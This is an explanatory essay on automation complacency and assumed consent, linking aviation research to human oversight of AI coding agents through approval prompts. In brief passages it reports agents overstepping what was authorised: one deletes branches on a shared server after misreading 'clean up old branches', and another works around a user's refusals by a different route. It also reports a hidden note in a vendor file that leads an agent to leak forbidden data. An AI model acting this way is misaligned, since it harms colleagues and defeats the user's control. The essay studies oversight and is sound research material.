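# Complacency and assumed consent in long-running human-machine systems

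## What do complacency and assumed consent mean?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its risks warrant, so that the person in charge misses its failures or notices them late. Assumed consent means treating someone as having agreed to an action because they agreed before, raised no objection or clicked without considering it. Aviation researchers have studied complacency for decades, and many people have encountered assumed consent when closing a cookie banner to reach a web page. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps, raise both problems because the user has to watch for mistakes and authorise actions, often with the same keystroke.

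### An afternoon of approvals

A programmer spends an afternoon with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, the agent stops before many of its commands and shows an approval prompt, a request for a person to accept or reject an action before the system takes it. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The programmer can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about commands that start the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or reject it.

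A fictional programmer is working with a coding agent that asks her to approve its actions. At one o'clock she reads the whole prompt and thinks about it before answering yes. By three she has answered fifty prompts, nearly all of them for tests and package installs, and her finger is on the key before the text appears. Twice she has picked "don't ask again" to avoid interruptions. At half past four she types "clean up old branches", meaning leftover lines of work on her own machine. The agent lists the branches on the shared server, picks out those that match a pattern and asks to delete them, and she approves. The misread instruction comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which adapts it from the company's internal log of incidents.

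She may have checked less often than she should have for a command that can destroy colleagues' work, which would be automation complacency. The prompts may also have lost their effect through repetition. That would be habituation, in which a response to a stimulus, such as a warning, weakens because the stimulus keeps recurring. Or perhaps she read the agent's one-line description and relied on it instead of looking at the list of branches. That would be automation bias, which means using an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the information oneself. Her two "don't ask again" answers are standing permissions, which cover future actions without further prompts. Anyone who later argues that she must have wanted the deletion because she had said yes to everything else that day is relying on assumed consent.

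Her employer could respond in several ways. A session-start check would have her review the agent's goals, its permissions and any changes before the next period of use. In a random audit, someone would carefully review a few of her real approvals, chosen by chance. The employer could also insert a planted test item, a known fault or threat, to see whether she catches it. With enough of these items, the employer could measure her catch rate, the share of the harmful or faulty actions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this kind, in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one planted dangerous command and 143 stopped it, a catch rate of 13.6%. Or the employer could hand the decisions to an automated reviewer, a program that allows or blocks a system's actions in place of a person's approval. The prompt's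 "auto mode" option does this.

### Complacency and what people mistake for it

An older definition comes from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US programme that collects incident reports from pilots and controllers. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state" (quoted in Gawron, 2019, *Nothing Can Go Wrong*). This fits the programmer at three o'clock rather well. But it describes a state of mind, which nobody can observe directly, and an investigator can too easily infer that someone was complacent just because a failure went unnoticed.

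Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, compared competing definitions of complacency and drew out three features. A person monitors an automated system, the monitoring is less frequent than some standard or optimum, and performance is observably worse, usually because the person misses a malfunction or reacts to it late. These features describe behavior rather than mood or self-satisfaction, so a researcher can count how often someone checks the system and how many faults they miss.

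The reference to a standard matters because a programmer who skims forty test runs and reads every deletion may be using her attention sensibly. Researchers still dispute how much checking is right. The requirement that performance suffer creates a different problem. If two programmers skim in the same way and only one of their agents makes a mistake, only the programmer whose agent made it meets the definition. Experimenters avoid this by giving every participant the same faults, but an employer looking at a single bad afternoon cannot.

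Some researchers measure complacency as an attitude instead. Gawron describes a 20-item questionnaire by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, including one item about whether cash machines save people time. However, a person can have a high opinion of cash machines and still check the money they dispense. In a later experiment with 40 students, high scorers did worse both at monitoring an automated system and at a manual tracking task, so the questionnaire may measure something broader than complacency about automation.

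Automation bias overlaps with complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role in both. A complacent supervisor checks the system too rarely, while someone with automation bias looks at the machine's advice and checks nothing else. This can lead to an omission error (doing nothing because the aid raised no alarm) or a commission error (doing the wrong thing because the aid recommended it). Approval prompts allow both failings, because a prompt is something to inspect and also, in effect, the agent's recommendation to go ahead.

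Habituation is a response to the prompt itself and doesn't depend on whether the programmer thinks the agent is reliable. The programmer might deeply distrust the agent and still stop noticing its requests, much as people who live by a railway stop hearing the trains. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had worried about permissions "quite a bit" at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and stopped caring. This account is consistent with habituation, growing trust or both.

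Tiredness also differs from complacency, because it can occur in tasks that involve no automation. So can the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection during long watches. Someone watching a screen for rare signals will start to miss them after a while even if there is no machine to trust. Kaber and Endsley, whom Gawron quotes, list the vigilance decrement and complacency as separate consequences of taking people out of direct control. Jones and Endsley sorted 143 aviation incidents from 1986 to 1992 and gave over-reliance on automation its own category, separate from distraction by another task, which was the most frequent reason for a failure to monitor. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency until someone has ruled out tiredness, the vigilance decrement and distraction.

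Writers on AI agents often use "approval fatigue" for all of this. Anthropic applies the term to people who stop paying close attention to what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle users' files, links it to people who switch prompts off because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds per session. People in either group may be well rested. A programmer can click through prompts because she has stopped noticing them, trusts the agent, or wants to get on with her work. Sleep should cure tiredness, but it would do little to change a settled belief that the agent is always right.

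### What makes consent deliberate

Whether the programmer looked is a separate question from whether she agreed. Consent is deliberate when the person knows what is proposed, could refuse, and decides about this particular action or class of actions. She can click to approve an action even when any of these conditions is missing.

People may lack the knowledge that consent requires because they don't read the prompt, but even careful readers may not learn enough from it. Approval prompts tend to show commands and leave out their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A note hidden in a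 vendor's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can read every word of the prompt and still authorise what she had forbidden.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer bad requests when they have more information. Participants who saw a conventional prompt approved 66 of 120 requests that broke the user's instructions. Another group, who also saw the exact details of the action, the original instruction and a full log of earlier steps, approved 39 of 120. This group also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (105 of 120, against 110). Missing information therefore caused a good part of the bad approvals, but many remained even when participants had that information.

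For people to have the power to refuse, a refusal must have some effect, which the usual "no" button does not guarantee. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent stopped asking and continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether that route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should let people distinguish between rejecting a single action and ruling out a whole approach. Refusing can also become burdensome while remaining possible. Another interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster. Such interruptions are hardly coercion, but they give people a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with the action.

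The requirement of a decision matters because a person can press a button that permits a whole class of future actions while deciding only to dismiss a prompt. In the small user study reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. The study shows that this can happen, but its sample is too small to show how common it is.

Consent to one act, standing permission and inferred consent differ in what the person has decided. A "yes" to `npm test` covers one run. With "yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository, whereas an approval to modify files lapses when the session ends. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that some offer the choice between always, once and never that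 people know from their phones. Choosing "always" can be a deliberate decision about a class of actions, as when someone has thought about what her tests do and would rather not be asked about them again. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may not fit a later context. For example, `npm test` runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests, so the rule's effect can change even if the rule stays the same.

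Consent is inferred when someone has made no decision about an action, but another person or a program takes their silence or habits as agreement. Anthropic's engineers encountered this problem with their automated reviewer, which has to judge from the user's messages and the agent's actions whether the user authorised a step. In most of the misses they examined, the reviewer correctly recognised the danger but misjudged consent. It found what they call "approval-shaped evidence", such as earlier approval of a similar action, or a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) that didn't mention overwriting the project's history.

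Salerno and colleagues add that one approval is not a pattern. They argue that even repeated approval should not by itself count as evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. That seems right for the programmer, whose fifty approvals by three o'clock are very weak evidence of consent to deleting branches. Still, some inference is unavoidable, because no one could list every step in advance. A person who asks an agent to fix a failing test has surely agreed to its running that test again. How much a system may infer presumably depends on how much harm would follow if it were wrong.

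### Checking a system and authorising it

An operator oversees a system by checking whether it works, whereas a person consents to it by authorising what it does. A surgical patient, for example, consents to an operation without monitoring the anaesthetic. The nurse who counts the instruments checks the work but cannot consent on the patient's behalf.

An agent can do something correctly without being authorised to do it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to an entire workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed other projects too. Those edits may have been flawless, but nobody had asked for them. An agent can also make a mistake while doing something authorised, as when a user authorises the deletion of a temporary folder and the agent gets the path wrong.

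A user can consent before the work starts, but oversight has to continue while the work is under way. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can oversee, intervene in and interrupt a high-risk AI system, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a consent screen at the start of a workflow does not provide this. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), the result of a workshop with thirty experts, says that effective oversight requires enough power to intervene, enough access to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and repairing problems. A yes/no prompt gives a user some power to intervene, but often not much else on that list.

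The two also differ in what can replace a person's attention to each action. An employer who audits a random 20 of 400 approvals learns something about how well the agent works, but the audit does not authorise the other 380. A standing permission could authorise all 400 without anyone checking them. An automated reviewer can do much of the checking, and in Anthropic's test one blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that most testers had let through. But it can only estimate what the user has agreed to and cannot agree to anything on the user's behalf.

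Yet one click on an approval prompt is often taken as both review and permission. When the programmer presses "yes" at half past four, the record shows that a human reviewed the deletion and that its owner allowed it, and neither is really true. Even people who review code carefully may approve actions without checking them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote still often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, which was not significantly different.

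*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents by the role their design gives the user. The two roles with the least involvement are "approver" and "observer". Claude Code's manual mode makes the programmer an approver of individual commands. By late afternoon she is approving them without looking, so she is doing less than an observer, who would watch what the agent does.

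## Why do people stop watching a system that keeps working?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that watching a machine do a job can be harder than doing the job. Her paper deals mainly with the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider human operators unreliable and inefficient. But they leave the operators every task they cannot work out how to automate, including noticing when the automation has gone wrong.

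Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. Designers therefore add alarms, but an alarm can fail too, and operators who have seen the equipment behave acceptably for a long time will not be looking out for a failed alarm. A classic remedy is to make operators keep a log, which forces them to look at the instruments, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

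Bainbridge's other objection applies even to an operator whose attention never lapses. A company installs a control computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer considers more factors and works faster, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet the company may have automated those decisions because human judgement was not good enough. She called this monitoring an "impossible task". People face the same problem when they have to approve code that an agent wrote faster than they could read it.

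Long stretches of good performance also make operators worse at stepping in. Manual skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again when the automation fails and the plant needs a more skilled operator than usual. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it, so the readings look normal until the controller can correct no further. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

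Most of this is argued from industry experience, and the half-hour limit comes from watch-keeping tasks that need not involve any automation. To show that automation itself makes people less watchful, an experimenter has to vary how the automation behaves and keep the rest of the job the same.

### Three tasks at once

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this with a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Forty people worked through four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the aircraft's fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to catch those themselves.

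The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some participants, reliability stayed high or stayed low throughout, and for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. Participants whose routine stayed equally reliable caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

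In a second experiment, the participants had only the monitoring to do. They caught nearly every malfunction, whether the automation's reliability was steady or variable, so the malfunctions were easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other work to do and the automation's reliability was steady.

Participants in the experiment's consistent condition all supervised automation whose performance never changed, but for some it was consistently good and for others consistently poor. The result therefore doesn't quite show that reliable machines make people careless. When performance is constant, a supervisor may settle early on how often to check and have no reason to reconsider, whereas a supervisor whose machine gets noticeably better and worse every ten minutes has repeated reasons to do so.

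These participants met far more failures than a pilot would in a normal working day. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) moved closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came late. This fits the idea that complacency builds up as the machine keeps working, but a late failure also comes after a longer watch, so the vigilance decrement could account for some of the difference.

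De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues (1999), in *Driver behavior in a emergency situation in the automated highway system*, staged a single failure in a driving simulator. Twenty people drove normally and also rode in a car that controlled itself in a platoon, a line of vehicles travelling close together. Their heart rates and their own reports indicated less activation and less mental effort when the car was driving. When the system failed, drivers had to take over speed control to avoid ending up 0.1 metres from the vehicle in front. Only half of them did. In *Automatisch rijden*, a later set of lecture slides, de Waard reports that 50% did not respond at all.

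De Waard and colleagues read this as evidence that drivers are susceptible to complacency, which is plausible, but the drivers may also have failed to realise that anything was wrong, or have expected the car to correct itself. The researchers allow for this in their recommendations, which are to make the status of the automation clear and its failures conspicuous, and to give drivers a less passive role. A simulator session is also weak evidence of what happens to drivers who use such a system every day for months.

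### An experiment that found almost no effect

Four years before the three-task experiment, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration looked for complacency and found almost none. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students monitor a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to spot pairs at the same altitude on the same path. This took some effort because they had to keep comparing the numbers next to each aircraft. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs and that catching them was an important part of their job.

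The aid missed two conflicts per student, one about 15 minutes into the session and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that students with the aid would come to depend on it and do worse on these conflicts than students without it, especially towards the end. But the aided students caught 35 of 40, and the unaided students caught 36.

The two groups differed in speed, but not at the predicted time. At the aid's first miss, the aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to notice the conflict, and the unaided students took 14.1. A few very slow responses produced much of that gap. By the second miss, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. The gap had narrowed mainly because the unaided students had slowed down.

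Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed alert because they took their role as backup seriously. They noted that students in such experiments often behaved as if they were controlling real aircraft, and both groups afterwards gave similar ratings for effort and attentiveness. They also cautioned that the result might hold only for relatively short periods of monitoring. That caution is hard to reconcile with later work, because Parasuraman and colleagues found a large effect after 20 minutes and these students watched for two hours.

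A better explanation is that the students had little else to do. They had to respond to other events on the same screen, such as an aircraft losing its altitude reading, but they had no separate manual task to take them away from the radar. Their situation was therefore closer to the monitoring-only experiment of 1993, in which detection was also very good. The study was also small. Each group had only 40 chances to catch a missed conflict, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected.

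### Pilots, controllers and practice

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers rather than students, who might be a poor guide to how professionals behave. In the simulation, pilots and controllers shared decisions about routes, and the controllers had an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. They performed better and had a lower mental workload with the aid when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than without it.

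So the aid was useful, but it was a liability when it was wrong. Neither experiment was designed to determine whether it is worth having, which depends on how often it is wrong and how serious a missed conflict would be.

Not every study of professionals finds that monitoring makes them perform clearly worse. In an earlier simulation, sixteen experienced controllers spent two hours at an automated radar task. Half controlled it themselves, and half monitored while the computer controlled it. The group in control seemed to do better overall, but the difference in detection times was not significant. With eight people in each group, that is weak evidence either way.

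Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices. Pilots, for example, missed failures in simulations much like the one from 1993. The review also concluded that simple practice does not cure the problem. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 non-pilots on the automation for either 30 or 60 minutes before testing them in a flight simulation, and consistently high reliability still made them more complacent.

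In an hour of uneventful practice with a machine, a person learns where the controls are and how the tasks fit together. They also get an hour's evidence that nothing bad happens when they look away.

### Where the attention goes

If competing work draws people away, they should look at the automated task less. Metzger and Parasuraman recorded the controllers' eye movements and found that those who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less. An aid that reports conflicts gives busy controllers a reason to look elsewhere, but the radar display was where they would have seen the conflict that the aid failed to report.

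Putting the automated display where the person is already looking doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Effects of Display Superimposition on Monitoring of Automation*, Duley, Westerman and colleagues (1997) laid the gauges that people had to monitor over the display for the manual tracking task, so both were in the same line of sight. People still missed the automation's failures. They could look straight at a gauge and not take in what it showed, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down a reading without noticing it.

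A supervisor can neglect a machine by looking at it too rarely or by looking at it without thinking about it, and an eye tracker detects only the first kind of neglect. Recording how long an approval prompt stays open on someone's screen wouldn't help an employer much either, because it shows at most that the person had time to read it.

People's attention can also drift when they have no other task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*, asked six volunteers at ONERA, a French aerospace research centre, to steer a drone around obstacles on a radar screen. On one day they steered it themselves. On another, the system steered, and they pressed one button to acknowledge each change of course and another if they saw a collision coming. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and about every two minutes the volunteers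 answered a questionnaire about what they had just been thinking.

Someone who steers by hand presses buttons and someone who supervises usually does not, so a difference in mind wandering between them might come from keeping busy. Gouraud and colleagues therefore used an acknowledgement button to make the number of button presses the same in both conditions. In the first half of the session, mind wandering did not differ significantly between the conditions. In the second half, the median share of reports that described mind wandering was 40% when people steered and 80% when the system did. The people supervising were still expected to acknowledge every manoeuvre, much like a programmer answering approval prompts in the third hour of a session.

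The study had only six participants, and the researchers presented it as preliminary. They measured mind wandering but did not report how many failures people missed because of it. An earlier study of pilots that they discuss found no significant link between the level of automation and mind wandering, although pilots' minds wandered more when they were not interacting with their surroundings. But if the effect is real, it limits the lesson from 1993 that people monitor well when they have nothing else to do, because their minds may still wander if the session is long and dull enough.

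A common suggestion for keeping operators alert is to artificially raise the rate of signals. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to do this by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would then stop trusting the system. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operator still made the decisions, and checking the computer added to the work.

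### Do people stop checking because they trust the machine?

Parasuraman and Riley list workload, the machine's reliability and consistency, and how conspicuous its status indicators are as factors in how people monitor automation. These are all features of the job or the equipment, whereas most people would probably say that a complacent operator trusts the machine too much. Parasuraman and Riley do treat trust as one influence on whether people use automation, alongside workload and risk, but they warn that these factors interact and that people differ a great deal, which makes behavior hard to predict.

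Surprisingly, there is only weak direct evidence that people who say they trust a machine more also check it less. Parasuraman and Manzey could cite few studies that measured both trust and checking in the same people and found a clear relationship.

The platoon drivers had reservations about the system, yet half of them did not intervene when it failed. Most preferred a one-second gap to the car in front over a quarter-second gap. They also disliked the loss of control and rated the emergency as riskier than any other condition. They gave these ratings after the drives, so the failure may have caused some of their unease, and the ratings can't establish how they felt in the minutes before it. The ratings do at least show that a driver who fails to take over isn't necessarily enthusiastic about the system.

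Part of the difficulty is that people are poor judges of their own attention. In the 1989 radar study, the students without the aid took 19.8 seconds on average to spot aircraft at the same altitude during the first hour and 30.4 seconds during the second. Afterwards, they said they were more tired and bored, but reported no change in how difficult the task was or how much effort it took. If people can take about 50% longer without feeling that the work has become harder, researchers should not expect what people say about their trust in a system to match very closely how much they check it.

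None of this rules out trust as a cause. People might act on trust without being able to report it, and a better measure might reveal the link. A recent study of seventeen serving military aviators set out to compare how much pilots say they trust automation with how much they use it, because the relationship is still unclear. For now, an employer who wants to know whether staff are still checking an automated system would do better to count the checks than to ask staff how they feel about the system.

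### How neglect leads to more neglect

Parasuraman and Manzey combine these findings in a model of both complacency and automation bias. It begins with what they call complacency potential, a person's readiness to leave the automation unchecked. This readiness depends on how reliable and consistent the automation is, how much it does on its own, and the person's general attitudes to technology and confidence in their own abilities.

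In the model, readiness biases a person's attention only when circumstances push in the same direction, most obviously when other tasks compete for their time. The person's condition on the day also matters at this stage. Once their attention is biased, they look at the underlying information less often, or look at it without taking it in, and lose track of what the system is doing.

While the automation works, this neglect doesn't visibly affect the outcome. If the automation fails, the person may make an omission error or a commission error. In the model, both result from the same lapse of attention.

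Two feedback loops then affect how closely people watch the machine later. In the more common one, a person neglects the machine, saves some effort and nothing goes wrong, so they are more willing to neglect it next time. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless about a risk because their carelessness keeps being rewarded. In the other loop, a person notices a failure, becomes less willing to leave the machine alone, and goes back to checking it.

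The loops are badly matched. Suppose that one in every 500 actions an agent proposes is harmful. A programmer who approves everything unread will be right 499 times for each time she is wrong, and each of the 499 will feel like confirmation. If the agent improves and only one action in 5,000 is harmful, each mistake does as much damage as before, but she now gets ten times as much encouragement between one mistake and the next. (Whether she is wrong to check less as the agent improves is a separate matter, and depends on what a mistake would cost.)

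For a failure to make an operator more careful, she also has to find out about it. An operator who sees a tank overflow knows at once that something has failed. A programmer who approves a bad change to a configuration file might not learn of it for weeks, by which time she may not connect the damage with her approval, or a colleague might fix it without telling her. People who miss more failures have fewer chances to learn from them. This may help to explain why, in a 1993 study, even consistently poor automation did not keep people on their guard.

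Some evidence suggests that people check a system more carefully after seeing it fail than after only being warned that it can. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained people to run a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Half of them saw the aid make mistakes during the training, while the researchers only told the others that it could. Those who had seen the mistakes later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

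Gouraud and colleagues found that mind wandering dipped slightly in the last quarter of the automated session, just after the system made its only error. They attributed the dip to reduced complacency. That explanation fits the model, but with six people and one error, the dip could easily be chance.

The radar study is harder to reconcile with the model. All the aided students caught the aid's first miss, so they knew from experience that it could fail. The model predicts that they should then have caught the next miss faster, but they improved by only about two seconds. Perhaps the discovery made them more watchful and two hours of monitoring cancelled out the benefit, since the unaided students slowed down by almost ten seconds over the same period. Or perhaps the warning at the start had already made them about as watchful as they would get. The study cannot distinguish between these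 explanations.

### Tired people sometimes check more

A tired supervisor is not necessarily careless, although people who talk about "approval fatigue" assume so. In an experiment on sleep loss, researchers gave people an automated decision aid after an extended period without sleep. The aid helped protect their performance from the effects of sleep loss, and the sleepy participants were more attentive to the possibility that it might fail. The researchers suggest that the participants knew they were impaired and compensated by putting some of their remaining effort into checking.

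Complacency may depend on how much a person thinks checking is needed, rather than on how tired they are. If so, a rested, confident programmer who has seen a thousand good approvals may well be a greater risk than one who has been up all night, because the tired programmer has an obvious reason to take extra care.

The experiment shows that people can become less complacent as they get more tired, but it should not reassure anyone who schedules long shifts. The participants had lost enough sleep to notice, and they knew that researchers were studying their performance. Someone who is slightly tired at the end of an ordinary day may not notice, and so would not know to compensate. Effort that goes into checking the aid is also no longer available for the rest of the work.

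### Does AI advice have the same effect?

The classic experiments used automation that did one narrow task, such as watching gauges or comparing altitudes. An AI system that writes, diagnoses or plans gives its user much more to check, and often no single reading would reveal a mistake. There is some recent evidence that people check such systems less as they come to rely on them, but it is less direct than the evidence from the laboratory experiments.

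Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People reported less critical thinking about a task when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability. This looks like the link between trust and checking that researchers struggled to find in older studies. However, both confidence and critical thinking were self-reported, and the radar students showed how far self-reports can differ from performance. The survey was also done only once, so it cannot show whether anyone checked less as they kept using AI.

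*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined four Polish centres that had begun using an AI system to point out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without the AI, some from before the centres introduced it and some from after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

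The doctors may have got used to letting the AI direct their eyes and searched less actively when it was off. That would closely resemble complacency, except that the doctors knew they had no machine to rely on in those procedures. The drop could also reflect a loss of skill of the kind Bainbridge described. Patients were not randomly assigned to the earlier or later period, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

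Missed errors are also harder to study when a system gets worse without any visible fault. In 2026, researchers were testing whether people notice these silent failures, and how that depends on the failure's severity, the kind of error and the system's initial reliability. They had not yet established how much reliability a system must lose before the person monitoring it stops treating its mistakes as routine and reports a failure.

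## Is it a mistake to check a reliable system less often?

A programmer who checks her agent less as it gets better may be using her time well. Someone with several jobs cannot watch all of them at once, and it makes sense to look least often at whatever is least likely to go wrong. In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency, and Moray returned to it in a 2003 paper. Even a supervisor who divides her attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the reliable machine fails, so a missed failure doesn't prove that she was complacent.

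The objection applies to the 1993 three-task experiment, in which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh counted how many malfunctions people caught but did not work out how often people should have looked at the gauges. The controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's study who looked at the radar less and missed a conflict may also have checked it at a reasonable rate and been unlucky.

### Complacent, well calibrated or sceptical

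Moray and Inagaki wanted researchers to compare how often a person checks with how often an ideal supervisor would check. A complacent person checks less often than the ideal supervisor, and a well-calibrated person (Moray's word is "eutactic") checks at about the ideal rate. A sceptical person checks more often, and the extra checks take time from other work.

Moray and Inagaki used the sampling theorem from communications engineering to calculate how often an operator should ideally check a system. To reconstruct a varying signal from separate readings, an engineer has to take readings at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. If the level in a tank can rise and fall at most once an hour, an operator needs to read it slightly more than twice an hour. By this standard, an operator who reads it every two hours is complacent, and one who reads it every minute is sceptical.

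The sampling theorem works reasonably well for a gauge that drifts, but not for a valve that suddenly sticks, because a sudden failure has no highest frequency from which to calculate a checking rate. It doesn't suit an agent's requests either, because they are separate events, and reading every second one would reveal nothing about those in between. The theorem also bases the rate only on how fast a gauge changes, not on what is at stake, so a slow gauge would get few readings even if a wrong value would destroy the plant.

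### When a check pays for itself

For separate actions, a better standard is whether the check is worth its cost. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the catch rate, L is the loss that stopping a harmful action would avoid, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose one in every 2,000 actions that an agent proposes is harmful, and each harmful action would cost 5,000 euros. The expected loss per action is then 5,000 ÷ 2,000, or 2.50 euros. If a programmer's time costs 60 euros an hour, taking 20 seconds to read a request properly costs 0.33 euros. If d is the probability that a check catches a harmful action, each check saves 2.50 × d euros on average. Checking is therefore worth the cost only if d is more than 0.33 ÷ 2.50, or about 13%.

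If she reads carefully and catches 80% of harmful actions, each check saves an average of 2 euros and costs 33 cents of her time. If her attention fades until she catches only 5%, each check saves 12.5 cents and still costs 33. The agent is as dangerous as before, but checking it now loses money. So a programmer who complains that approving requests is pointless may be right about the way she does it. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the planted commands. At these invented prices, each of their checks would save about a cent more than it cost.

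A careless check is usually also a quick one, which complicates the calculation. A two-second glance costs about 3 cents of reading time and would be worthwhile if it caught even 1.3% of harmful actions. But the true cost is higher, because the programmer also has to stop what she was doing and pick it up again, however quickly she reads.

The risk also varies widely between actions around the average of one in 2,000. Suppose a test run has a one in 50,000 chance of causing the same loss. The expected loss is then 10 cents, so even a perfect check would not be worth 33 cents. If deleting branches on a shared server has a one in 100 chance, the expected loss is 50 euros, and a check would be worth making even if it caught only 1% of the errors. It would be good calibration to skip the check for test runs and make it for branch deletions.

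In practice she doesn't know p, and her own experience is a poor guide to it. If one action in 500 were harmful rather than one in 2,000, about one programmer in seven would still get through 1,000 actions without a harmful one, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the agent was very safe.

She also may not bear the consequences of a mistake, since checking takes 20 seconds of her time but the deleted branches belong to her colleagues. If she is under pressure to finish her own work, it can be rational for her to check less than her employer would want. An employer who calls this complacency has misidentified the problem, which is what the job rewards.

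### Measuring checks against a complete one

In response to Moray and Inagaki's objection, researchers in Berlin measured checking more directly. In their training experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the information people looked at with the information they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. The group used the same approach in several later studies.

In these studies, people supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm and named the fault. The readings that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis stayed hidden until the person clicked on them, and then appeared for ten seconds. This let the computer record which readings each person opened. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings a person needed for each kind of fault. The verification score ranged from zero, if the person opened none of those readings,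 to one, if they opened them all.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested what people learn from failures in training. They warned all participants that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of them, it also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the experiment, the aid first stayed silent at the tenth fault. Of the participants who had only been warned, 80% did not respond before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced silent failures in training. At the next silent failure, the figures were 22% and 18%, so the first group seems to have learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned in training.

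People who had experienced missed alarms looked at more readings while no alarm was showing, but they did not check the aid's other function, diagnosis, more thoroughly. Both groups opened about 60% of the relevant readings. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the 23 participants accepted it, at nearly the same rate in both groups. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of each function that people will rely on. A programmer whose agent once deleted the wrong files might become careful about deletions but keep approving package installs without reading them.

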